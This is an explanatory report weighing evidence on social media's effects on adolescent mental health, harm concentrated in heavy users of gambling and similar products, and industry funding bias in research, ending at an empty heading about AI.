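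Haidt and Rausch's main objection is that the average combines experiments in which people gave up social media for different lengths of time. A heavy user who stops for a day may feel restless and cut off, as a smoker does, and feel better only after a week or more. Suppose that experiments lasting a few days find a change of −0.10 and an equal number of longer ones find +0.20. The average is 0.05, which describes neither kind. Haidt and Rausch say that the longer experiments tend to show a benefit.

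This is a good reason to report short and long experiments separately. But Haidt and Rausch regrouped the studies after the results were known, and a cutoff chosen then can favor the conclusion a researcher prefers. Ferguson also worries that participants guess what the researchers expect. That problem may be worse in longer trials, because people who have given up Instagram for three weeks want to think it was worthwhile.

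The 2020 election experiments are a fairer test of the argument about duration, because they lasted six weeks and were far larger than most of the studies in Ferguson's review. The benefits were 0.04 to 0.06, smaller than his average and much smaller than Haidt and Rausch's argument implies. The participants were adults, though, so the effect on young teenagers could still be larger.

### Harm to whole groups

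Haidt has another reason to think experiments understate the harm. When one girl leaves Instagram, her friends are still on it. She may miss their plans and jokes, and the gossip and worry about looks will still reach her at school. If everyone left, she would not be left out, and her friends might spend more time together in person. In a simple model,

change in her well-being = effect of leaving herself + effect of her friends leaving

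If the first effect is 0.05 and the second 0.15, an experiment on individuals will measure 0.05, but a ban that everyone obeyed would produce 0.20. The second effect could also be zero or negative, for example if her friends had been supporting one another online.

A study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that the second effect is real, at least in people's preferences. College students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. This shows that many users feel trapped, but it doesn't show that a ban would make them less depressed.

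The spread of Facebook provides a more direct test. Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another from 2004, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with that at colleges still waiting. They estimated the effect as

(change at colleges that received Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still without it)

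An index of poor mental health rose by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, an increase about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The evidence suggests that an important reason was students comparing themselves unfavorably with other students.

This estimate includes any harm that students did to one another through Facebook, yet it is about the same size as the 0.09 from the first deactivation experiment. The comparison therefore shows no sign that group effects are many times larger than individual ones. It is a rough comparison, because early Facebook had no algorithmic feed, "like" button or smartphone app, and its users were college students. Smartphone apps might have much larger group effects on a class of 12-year-olds. In a similar study, Vuorre and Przybylski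 (2023) compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no evidence of widespread damage, although countries differ in far more ways than colleges do.

To measure group effects, researchers need to restrict social media use in whole groups chosen at random. Orben is co-leading a trial in Bradford, England, designed to limit social media for entire school year groups instead of individual pupils.

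### Australia's age limit

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. In principle this should test the effect of removing social media from a whole generation, but so far most of them are still using it.

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab to follow more than 4,000 children and their parents. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* compares children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and three months after.

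| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Used a restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |

About half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not checked their age. Few reported using a VPN or someone else's identification. Use of messaging services and online games increased. The share of young users whose parents did not know about their use rose from about a quarter to a third, which could be an unintended result of the law. Sport, time with friends and family, and signs of problematic use hardly changed.

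These results provide almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful, because use fell by only about five percentage points. Even if giving it up improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all children would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, which a survey of 4,000 could not reliably detect. Any group effects would also be small while most friends are still online.

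According to BMJ Group's summary, a smaller study in *The BMJ* surveyed 408 adolescents, mostly in New South Wales. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law reduced their daily use by about 18 percentage points. But daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, also covered by the law, and the groups were small.

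Families' impressions of Australia's social media ban vary with the survey. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* (2026) found that most parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health, although half of the children had kept at least some accounts. In the eSafety survey, nearly two-thirds of children said the ban had made no difference to them. People who support a law may also notice improvements that would have happened anyway.

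If platforms begin to check ages properly, researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over it, who are otherwise very similar. That comparison might understate the effect of the law, because the two groups are often in the same class, so a 15-year-old without an account may have friends who have one. Comparing Australia with a similar country that has no age limit would capture more of the effect on whole groups, but would also include the effects of anything else that changed in only one of the two countries.

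## Whether small averages hide serious harm in heavy users

An average drop in happiness of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that every user becomes slightly unhappier, or that a few become much unhappier and most are unaffected. Exploitation theorists often suggest the second when skeptics point to small correlations.

### How an average can hide a million people

Suppose that social media costs 5% of its users 0.5 standard deviations of well-being and costs the rest nothing. The average loss is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If p is the share affected and d is their loss, the correlation between being affected and low well-being is

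r = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p)) = 0.11

By Cohen's rule of thumb that is small, but among 20 million adolescents a million would be harmed.

Surveys would find an even weaker correlation, because they measure hours of use rather than who is affected. Suppose hours correlate at 0.3 with being affected, which in turn correlates at 0.11 with low well-being. If hours are otherwise harmless, their correlation with low well-being is only 0.3 × 0.11, or about 0.03. Recent reviews found higher correlations, of 0.06 and 0.09, so their results are consistent with a harmed minority of this size.

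Only some of the million affected adolescents would be in serious distress. An effect of half a standard deviation is five points on the distress scale used earlier. If 5% of unaffected adolescents are above the threshold for serious distress, about 12.6% of the affected ones will be, which is 76,000 extra cases.

The average also limits how much harm a minority could be suffering. If nobody benefits, an average loss of 0.05 could mean that 10% of users lose 0.5, or that 5% lose 1, but not that 20% lose 0.5. The harm could be greater if some people benefit. If 5% lose 0.5 and everyone else gains about 0.026, the average effect is zero.

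### Who spends the money

Gambling companies' records show how much a few customers can matter. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) analyzed a year of data from 139,152 British accounts with seven operators. They ranked customers by how much they staked rather than how much they lost, because some heavy gamblers finish the year ahead by luck.

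Account records don't show who has a gambling disorder, so researchers use surveys to identify it. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a survey in Finland by Grönroos and colleagues, and CT Mirror reports on a study commissioned by the state of Connecticut. For alcohol, Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018) combined two national surveys in *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?*, and the Institute of Alcohol Studies summarizes their results. For games, Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy spenders in digital games*, surveyed 2,308 Austrian students aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had made an in-game purchase in the past year.

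| Product | Group | Share of people or accounts | Share of the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling, Britain | Highest stakes | 1% | 37.4% | Forrest and McHale |
| Online gambling, Britain | Lowest stakes | 50% | 0.5% | Forrest and McHale |
| All gambling, Finland | Biggest spenders | 4.2% | 50% | *Gambling consumption and harm* |
| All gambling, Finland | Problem gamblers | 2.8% | 18.8% | *Gambling consumption and harm* |
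| Sports betting, Connecticut | Residents with gambling problems | 1.8% | 51.0% | CT Mirror |
| Lottery, Connecticut | Residents with gambling problems | 1.8% | 12.4% | CT Mirror |
| Alcohol, England | People drinking at harmful levels | 4% | 23% | Institute of Alcohol Studies |
| In-game purchases, Austria | Biggest spenders | 10% | 61.4% | Meschik and colleagues |
| In-game purchases, Austria | Positive screen for gaming disorder | 5.3% | 10.3% | Meschik and colleagues |

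Some concentration of spending among the heaviest customers is normal. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers provided 67% of sales on average. In online gambling, the top 20% provided 89%.

Heavy spending also does not always indicate a disorder. In the Finnish survey, 29% of the biggest gamblers had a gambling problem, and in the Austrian survey, 14% of the biggest spenders screened positive for gaming disorder. The biggest spenders among the Austrian students may still have been spending more than they could afford. They did not come from richer families than the others, and they spent about €1,000 a year on average, while half of the students who paid for anything had €50 a month or less to spend.

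Estimates of how much money comes from people with a disorder can be unstable. Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, surveyed regular British sports bettors twice. Those at moderate risk of problem gambling or worse were 13.1% of the sample and accounted for 28.5% of spending in the first period. In the second, they were 14.1% of the sample and accounted for 43.5% of spending. People reported their own spending, and a few very large figures can change such results. The differences between products were more consistent. In both periods, just over a third of online casino players were at moderate risk or worse and accounted for about 90% of the spending, while at-risk lottery players spent roughly in proportion to their numbers.

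### Why companies have a motive that averages don't show

A survey of well-being counts every person equally, but a company's revenue depends on how much each person spends. On Forrest and McHale's figures, an online gambling company would lose 0.5% of its revenue if the less active half of its customers left, and more than that if the top 1% cut their spending by 2%. When such a company tests two designs and keeps the one that earns more, it mostly learns what its heaviest customers respond to, so it can harm them without anyone intending to.

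The alcohol industry has a similar problem with moderation. *Alcohol Consumption Within Guideline Levels Could Mean a 38% Drop in Revenue*, by Pytell and Rastegar, reports the English study's estimate that revenue would fall by 38%, or £13 billion, if everyone drank within the official guidelines. The industry hopes that people will drink less but buy better drinks. In The Conversation's *Drinking responsibly is bad news for the alcohol industry*, the researchers say that the 25% of adults who exceed the guidelines provide 68% of revenue, so moderate drinkers would have to switch to much more expensive drinks to make up for the loss.

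A motive doesn't prove misconduct, and companies also have reasons not to act on it. Forrest and McHale point out that relying on a few customers exposes gambling companies to fines, spending limits and public hostility. The British regulator has said that one large operator cut high-spending customers' share of its income from 19% to 5% in three years.

The motive is probably weaker for social media, because advertisers pay for most of it and the length of a day limits how much any one person can use it. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) report in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, that 7.8% of girls aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries browsed social networks for more than seven hours on a typical weekday. If those girls averaged eight hours and the others were near the middle of the range they chose, a rough estimate from the chapter's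 data is that the 7.8% did about a fifth of all the browsing, which is disproportionate but much less so than in gambling.

### Light and heavy users by sex

Twenge and colleagues used a survey that asked more than 270,000 students to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and its results show how an average can mislead.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Average, less than an hour a day | 6.71 | 7.39 |
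| Average, more than seven hours a day | 6.07 | 7.20 |
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Extra risk of a score of 0–4 among the heaviest users | 49% | 44% |

The gap in average life satisfaction between heavy and light users was three times as large for girls as for boys, but heavy users' extra risk of very low satisfaction was nearly the same for both sexes. Heavy-using boys were also more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect 10, which raised their average. In Central and Eastern Europe, the correlation between use and satisfaction for boys was only −0.01, although heavy users were 59% more likely than light users to report low satisfaction.

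Twenge and colleagues conclude that correlations alone are a poor guide to harm. They cite the polio vaccine, whose correlation with paralytic polio is 0.01, although unvaccinated people were 3.56 times as likely to develop the disease. They are right that a small correlation can accompany a large relative risk. But trials had established that the vaccine prevents polio, and this survey can't show whether social media lowers anyone's satisfaction.

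Some of the pattern is also hard to attribute to social media. Students who never used it were more likely than light users to report very low satisfaction, and also more likely to report a perfect 10. Twenge and colleagues suggest that some non-users were poor or isolated, and that some students may have picked the highest option for every question, which would make them appear to be heavy users with a satisfaction score of 10.

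### Addictive use and suicidal behavior

The study that best supports the idea of a badly affected group measured signs of compulsion instead of hours of screen use. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, followed 4,285 American children with an average age of 10 at the start. The children answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games two, three and four years later. A statistical model then grouped children whose scores followed similar paths.

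Nearly a third of participants had increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from the age of 11. Those whose addictive-use scores for social media increased were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behavior as those with low scores (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). Those whose scores rose to a high peak were 2.39 times as likely (1.66 to 3.43). Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of the outcomes.

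According to The Star's *Real risk to youth mental health is 'addictive use', not screen time* (2025), 5.1% of the children had shown suicidal behavior, such as an attempt or preparation for one. If a third of them had increasing scores and the rest had low ones, the rates would be about 7.9% and 3.7%. That difference would be serious, but over 90% of the children with increasing scores would not have shown such behavior. The differences in other symptoms were smaller. Children with high scores for video games scored an average of two points higher on a scale of anxiety, low mood and similar problems, where a standard deviation is normally ten points.

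Xiao told The Star that the study did not establish cause, but that a long period of addictive use came before the mental health problems. The order is less clear than that, because the last addictive-use scores come from the fourth-year follow-up, where the data end. The scores also partly measure distress. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, Orben says that the high scorers increasingly felt that they used technology compulsively, that they used it to avoid their problems or that it was harming their lives. A child with more problems has more to avoid, and so may score higher. Orben adds that poor self-control might cause both the addictive use and the poor mental health.

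These groups are also much too large to be the few people who meet strict criteria for a disorder. Lisa Henderson, a psychologist at the University of York, notes in the same reaction that half of the children were in the high group for video games. "High" here means higher than the other group in the model.

### Effects that differ by person and age

Researchers can also look for a vulnerable minority by measuring each person many times. Patti Valkenburg's group at the University of Amsterdam asked adolescents about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, report that 46% felt better after browsing passively, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

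That result seems to identify a minority, but *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* reports a very different split. Over 100 days, 64.3% of adolescents had lower well-being on days when they used social media more, 24.4% showed no effect and 11.3% had higher well-being. The average effect was −0.08. The two splits measure different things because the other study compared moments, while this one compared days.

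Such counts can also make people look more different than they are. Suppose every adolescent had the same true effect of −0.08. An estimate from 100 days of one person's answers has a standard error of about 0.10, so if researchers counted anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as no effect, about 62% of people would appear harmed, 28% unaffected and 10% helped. The model used in the 100-day study reduces this problem by pulling each person's estimate toward the average, so its split is probably not all noise. But many people it counts as harmed were only slightly less happy on days of heavier use.

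Adolescents who feel worse after using social media may not stay vulnerable either. *Changing or stable?* compares two three-week studies held six months apart, with a COVID-19 lockdown in between. The effects of social media had changed for about half to two-thirds of the adolescents.

Age may be a more stable guide. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21 and found ages at which heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* gives these ages as 11–13 for girls and 14–15 for boys, and reports that the effects were small. In the Melbourne cohort, the largest difference was among girls of 12 and 13, which gives some support to the age range for girls.

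There is also evidence for a possible mechanism, sensitivity to likes. Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, analyzed more than 1.6 million Instagram posts and found that adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults. In an experiment with 194 people, losing likes affected adolescents' mood more than adults'. However, a comparison with adults doesn't explain why girls of 12 should be more sensitive than girls of 16.

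### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics can accept that some heavy users are in serious trouble and still deny that screens caused it. Christopher Ferguson, who wrote the skeptical meta-analyses, says that overuse can be "a red flag for other problems", which he thinks usually come from school or family. If so, taking the phone away would remove the warning sign without solving the problem. An older study, *Reciprocal Relationships between Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms and Screen Media Use*, grouped adolescents by whether their depressive symptoms were low, rising or falling, and found no substantial long-term link with screen use, which counts against a strong effect in either direction.

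The heaviest spenders are not always less happy than other players. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* compares players who did and didn't buy loot boxes, which are packages of random in-game items. Buyers' average score for problem gambling was about twice that of non-buyers (2.20 against 1.07), but their well-being scores were almost the same (46.1 against 45.8).

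Skeptics also distrust subgroup effects that researchers find after looking at the data. If social media had no effect on anyone, a researcher who tested 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% level would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Women under 25 appeared to benefit from leaving Instagram, but this could be a false positive of that kind.

Finally, a claim about a hidden minority can become impossible to disprove. If girls turn out not to be harmed, a defender can say that the harm is confined to girls of 12, then to lonely girls of 12, and so on. This is a fair objection to a vague claim, but not to one that specifies who is affected, how many there are and how much they lose. Connecticut's gambling study used a questionnaire to identify and count the affected minority, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) puts at about 50,000 people. According to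 the same study, the rate of problem gambling is fairly low and populations tend to adapt to legal gambling, but this does little to help those 50,000 people.

### A trial in heavy users

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to identify the vulnerable group in advance and then randomly assign some of its members to change their use. They could interview a representative sample of adolescents, check their devices' logs, and flag those who had repeatedly failed to cut down and whose sleep, schoolwork or friendships had suffered. They would then set strict limits for several months on a randomly chosen half of the flagged group and half of a comparison group of lighter users. Interviewers who didn't know which adolescents had limits would measure well-being.

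A trial also needs far fewer people if researchers choose the group in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each arm needs about 15.7 / d² people.

| Who takes part | Expected average effect | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| All users, 5% of whom lose 0.5 | 0.025 | About 25,000 |
| A flagged group, half of whom lose 0.5 | 0.25 | About 250 |
| Only people who lose 0.5 | 0.5 | About 63 |

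If social media seriously harms a minority, limiting use should help the flagged heavy users by roughly the predicted amount and hardly change the lighter users. If it harms everyone slightly, both groups should improve slightly. If heavy use is only a result of distress, limits should do little for either group.

Another group of flagged adolescents could receive treatment for depression or anxiety with no limits on their phones. If their phone use then fell, distress was probably causing at least some of it. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case limits and treatment would each help.

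The nearest existing test was a non-randomized study of a game. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compares spending before and after *Heroes of the Storm* removed loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent less afterward, and those with more severe problems cut their spending by a larger percentage. The main result was not significant in some analyses after correction for multiple tests, and lower spending doesn't show that anyone was happier. Still, the study tested a specific change in a group defined by an independent questionnaire. If a larger randomized trial of social media limits found no benefit in the flagged group, defenders could propose a different minority, but they would have to say how to identify it before the next trial began.

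## Who pays for the research, and whether it changes the findings

The company that makes a product usually has the most money to study it and the most to lose if a study finds harm. Some of its critics also have interests, because they sell books, treat patients or testify for plaintiffs. Each side dismisses the other's findings because of these interests.

### Funding and conclusions in nutrition research

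To test for funding bias, researchers usually collect many studies of one product and compare the industry-funded ones with the rest. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, did this for 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two team members judged the conclusions without knowing who had funded the studies, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, reports that among the 35 experiments in this set, none of the 16 funded by industry alone reached an unfavorable conclusion, while seven of the other 19 did.

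Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Five of the six reviews with industry ties found no clear link. The other 11 reviews reached 12 conclusions, only two of which were that there was no clear link. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, gave revised figures for reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Authors with food industry ties reached favorable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, and authors without them did so in one of nine.

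In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) classified 500 studies of meat and health and found the largest difference. In *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016) pooled eight earlier reports on various foods and found the smallest.

| Analysis | Studies compared | Measure | Ratio, industry to other | 95% confidence interval |
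|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser and colleagues | Soft drinks, juice and milk | Odds of a favorable conclusion | 7.61 | 1.27 to 45.73 |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | Reviews of sugary drinks and weight | Probability of finding no clear link | 5.00 | 1.29 to 19.34 |
| Mandrioli and colleagues | Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight | Probability of a favorable conclusion | 7.36 | 1.15 to 47.22 |
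| Chartres and colleagues | 340 nutrition studies | Probability of a favorable conclusion | 1.31 | 0.99 to 1.72 |
| Teimouri and colleagues | Meat and health | Odds of a favorable conclusion | 16.4 | 7.5 to 35.8 |

Ratios of odds look more dramatic than ratios of probabilities. In the meat studies, 54 of 78 with industry ties had favorable conclusions (69%), compared with 28 of 323 without (9%), so a favorable conclusion was about eight times as likely. But the odds ratio, which divides favorable studies by the remaining ones in each group, is

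(54 / 24) / (28 / 295) = 23.7

Adjusting for study design and quality reduced this to 16.4. Teimouri and colleagues describe the result as "16 times more likely", which overstates the difference in probability.

The pooled ratio of 1.31 is not statistically significant, but a ratio of probabilities can be small despite a large bias if most independent studies are also favorable. If 70% of independent studies favor a product, the ratio cannot exceed 1.43, even if every industry-funded study favors it.

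These comparisons don't show that money caused the difference, because companies choose what to fund. A study of lean beef and iron is more likely to please the meat industry than a study of bacon and cancer, whoever pays for it. The adjusted figure for meat doesn't account for such differences in topic. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2020), a survey of ten leading nutrition journals, has the same problem. Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows* reports that more than half of the articles with industry involvement favored business interests, compared with less than 10% of the others. But many of the others may have been on questions in which no company had a stake.

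A difference in findings also doesn't show which group is biased. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that independent researchers may be prejudiced too, but point out that the largest and best trials in children support a link between sugary drinks and weight.

### The sugar industry and the Harvard review

The most famous case of food industry influence dates from the 1960s, when the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, paid Harvard scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The foundation set the review's objective and saw drafts. The review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar and did not mention the foundation's role. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructed these events from the industry's internal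 documents in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016). In *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, Glantz told Scientific American that the episode delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades".

The historians Johns and Oppenheimer think this reads too much into the documents (*Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, 2018). CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarizes their case. The Harvard group had just completed a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was unhappy with the result. The sugar industry paid the group to review the literature only after that. They add that most experts already suspected fat, that scientists who blamed sugar also took food industry money, and that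 journals did not yet require authors to disclose such funding.

In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) replied that the historians had criticized news stories and press releases instead of their peer-reviewed papers, though Glantz's remark about decades does come from an interview. More recently, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reported that the industry had quietly funded two leading defenders of the fat theory, Ancel Keys and Fredrick Stare, since 1944. That makes the conflict of interest worse, but the funding began before the dispute about sugar and heart disease, so the funding can't by itself show that the money changed their views.

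The documents are good evidence that the sugar industry paid for a review it expected to like, and readers should have known this. The Harvard researchers who wrote the review already held the view the industry wanted to promote, so the documents are weak evidence that the industry changed the course of science.

### Social media researchers and the platforms

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for industry ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They counted a paper if any of its authors had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. By that standard, 49% of the papers had ties, but only 20% showed any in the published article. When the team added known ties among editors and likely ties among anonymous reviewers, the estimate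 rose to about 80%.

These figures measure contact with industry, and a paper with ten authors counts if one of them recently wrote something with a Microsoft employee. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. They found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, and about as common in mental health research as in the whole sample. Many ties probably went undetected, since public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs.

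Technology companies' control of data may affect the findings more than their funding does. A platform can randomly assign millions of users to different versions of a feed and record what they do. The company's own scientists can run these experiments whenever they like and have no obligation to share the results, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Outside researchers need the company's permission, so they rely heavily on surveys that ask teenagers to estimate their own screen time, which teenagers do badly. A company can then call the published evidence weak while holding much better data itself.

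Researchers who get a company's permission to study its platform still depend on that company. Meta helped run and pay for the experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the wider project, considered the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it a good model. Yet the experiments found that people felt slightly better without Facebook, which was not the result Meta would have wanted.

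### Meta's Project Mercury

In November 2025, court filings by US school districts suing Meta described an internal study called Project Mercury. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, the company started the study in 2019 and worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted by The National (2025). The filings allege that Meta then canceled further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Firstpost reports that one employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

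Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes". According to Firstpost, he explained that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the published experiments, and Meta could have released the result with that caveat. However, Meta took part in a much larger experiment on the same question in 2020, and the results are public, which weakens the accusation of a cover-up.

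The quotations come from Meta's opponents in court, who had an incentive to choose the most damaging ones, and the quotations don't include an effect size. If the effect was as small as in the published experiments, Project Mercury would hardly change the estimates of harm. It is more useful as evidence about which research gets published, because the public would probably never have heard of it without the lawsuit.

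### The critics' interests

Plaintiffs' lawyers usually receive a share of what their clients win. A partner at the law firm Lieff Cabraser helps lead the federal case, and the firm's page *Meta/Facebook/Instagram Snapchat YouTube TikTok Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* invites readers to see the brief against Meta. Expert witnesses in American lawsuits normally charge for their time. Lawyers on both sides choose experts whose opinions will help their case, so a jury hears a selected sample of scientific opinion even if every witness is sincere.

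Haidt and Barrett have written popular books that would lose much of their point if the harms turned out to be trivial. Ferguson, a skeptic, has a similar interest in the opposite conclusion because he co-wrote a book defending video games. Clinics that treat gaming or pornography addiction gain customers when more people accept the diagnosis, and drug companies benefit if doctors treat overeating as a disease.

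Advocates also do some of the research on funding bias. Lesser's co-author who classified the sponsors worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), which campaigns against sugary drinks. He did this without knowing the articles' conclusions, so he could not easily have tilted the result. Bak-Coleman, the lead author of the study of social media researchers, had argued a few months earlier that industry manipulation of technology research was well underway. He and his colleagues have understandably not released their data, because it would identify individuals, but other researchers therefore cannot easily check which ties they counted.

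Funding from a competitor can influence findings just as funding from the manufacturer can. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, the original version of the analysis of artificially sweetened drinks, found that all four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavorable conclusions about the drinks.

Lesser and colleagues argue that ordinary biases tend to cancel out, because one scientist makes a career by building a theory and another by debunking it, whereas company money always biases research in the same direction. They cite a study in which authors' financial interests predicted the conclusions of clinical trials but their other interests did not. This is a good reason to worry more about industry funding than about ambition. But expert fees and book sales are financial interests too, and biases cancel out only if a field has enough people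 on both sides. Researchers have rarely measured how much such interests affect findings, so there is no good estimate to compare with the ratios for industry.

### How bias gets in

Funding can distort the evidence without anyone falsifying data. A soda company can fund sound studies of exercise and obesity and leave the effects of soda to others. Sponsors can also choose a favorable comparison. Juice may look healthy compared with soda but not compared with whole fruit. Critics of screen time can do the same by comparing an hour on Instagram with an hour of sport instead of an hour of television.

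Selective publication can hide most of a real effect. Suppose that a drink causes 0.10 standard deviations of harm, and that many trials estimate this with a standard error of 0.10. If the sponsor publishes only the half with the most favorable results, the average published estimate will be

0.10 − 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.02

If the true harm equals one standard error and funders publish only the trials whose estimates fall below it, the published estimates will average about 0.80 standard errors too low. That is the distance from the center of a bell curve to the average of its lower half. Every published trial would be honestly reported, but together they would understate the harm by four-fifths. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes a possible example, in which the sugar industry ended an animal study that had begun to suggest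 harm and never published the results. The industry's trade association said the study ended because of delays and cost.

Bias can also enter when researchers interpret their results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-funded animal studies of these cholesterol drugs measured smaller benefits than other studies. Yet 18 of 19 industry-funded studies had favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, though chance could explain the difference in conclusions.

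Preregistration helps detect several of these problems. Researchers publish their hypothesis, comparison and main outcome before they collect data, so readers can see whether they later changed the outcome or never reported the study. Shared data let critics try other analyses. Twenge and Haidt could challenge Orben and Przybylski's estimate in detail because both sides used the same public surveys.

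Safeguards such as a published analysis plan don't prevent a sponsor from choosing a convenient question. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials, only five of which had made their data available to others. The results favored the sponsor in 89% of trials with an available analysis plan and 88% of those without one. These high rates may be partly because companies run large trials mainly on drugs that did well in smaller ones.

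### How much to discount a finding

Nutrition researchers disagree about how suspicious to be of industry funding. Lawrence (2023) argues in *The need for particular scrutiny of claims made by researchers* that claims by people with ties to makers of ultra-processed food need close scrutiny. The Academy of Nutrition Sciences says in a position paper, *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, that studies sponsored by the food industry are not necessarily more biased than others.

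Bayes' rule shows what a sensible discount might look like. Suppose that an independent study finds no harm 80% of the time when a product is harmless and 30% of the time when it is harmful, and that for an industry-funded study the figures are 95% and 70%. These numbers are invented. A reader who starts out thinking that harm is as likely as not should then reach these probabilities that the product is harmful:

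| Result | Independent study | Industry-funded study |
|---|---|---|
| No harm found | 27% | 42% |
| Harm found | 78% | 86% |

The industry study's finding of no harm is weaker evidence than the same finding from an independent study, but it still lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 42%. If the industry study finds harm, that is stronger evidence than the same result from an independent one, because the sponsor had reason to avoid it. Likewise, a report that a product seems safe deserves extra weight when it comes from someone who campaigns against the product.

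How much skepticism a study warrants also depends on how much freedom the researchers had in choosing their evidence and methods. A company-funded review that gives no rules for choosing its evidence warrants strong skepticism, and so does a plaintiff's expert report. A large preregistered trial with open data and a fair comparison warrants only a little, whoever paid for it.

Funding alone can't refute a finding, because a biased researcher can still be right. The dairy industry, for example, paid for the Harvard study that implicated butter. To reject a result, a critic has to find a flaw in the study or better evidence against it.

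## How far the human evidence bears on AI

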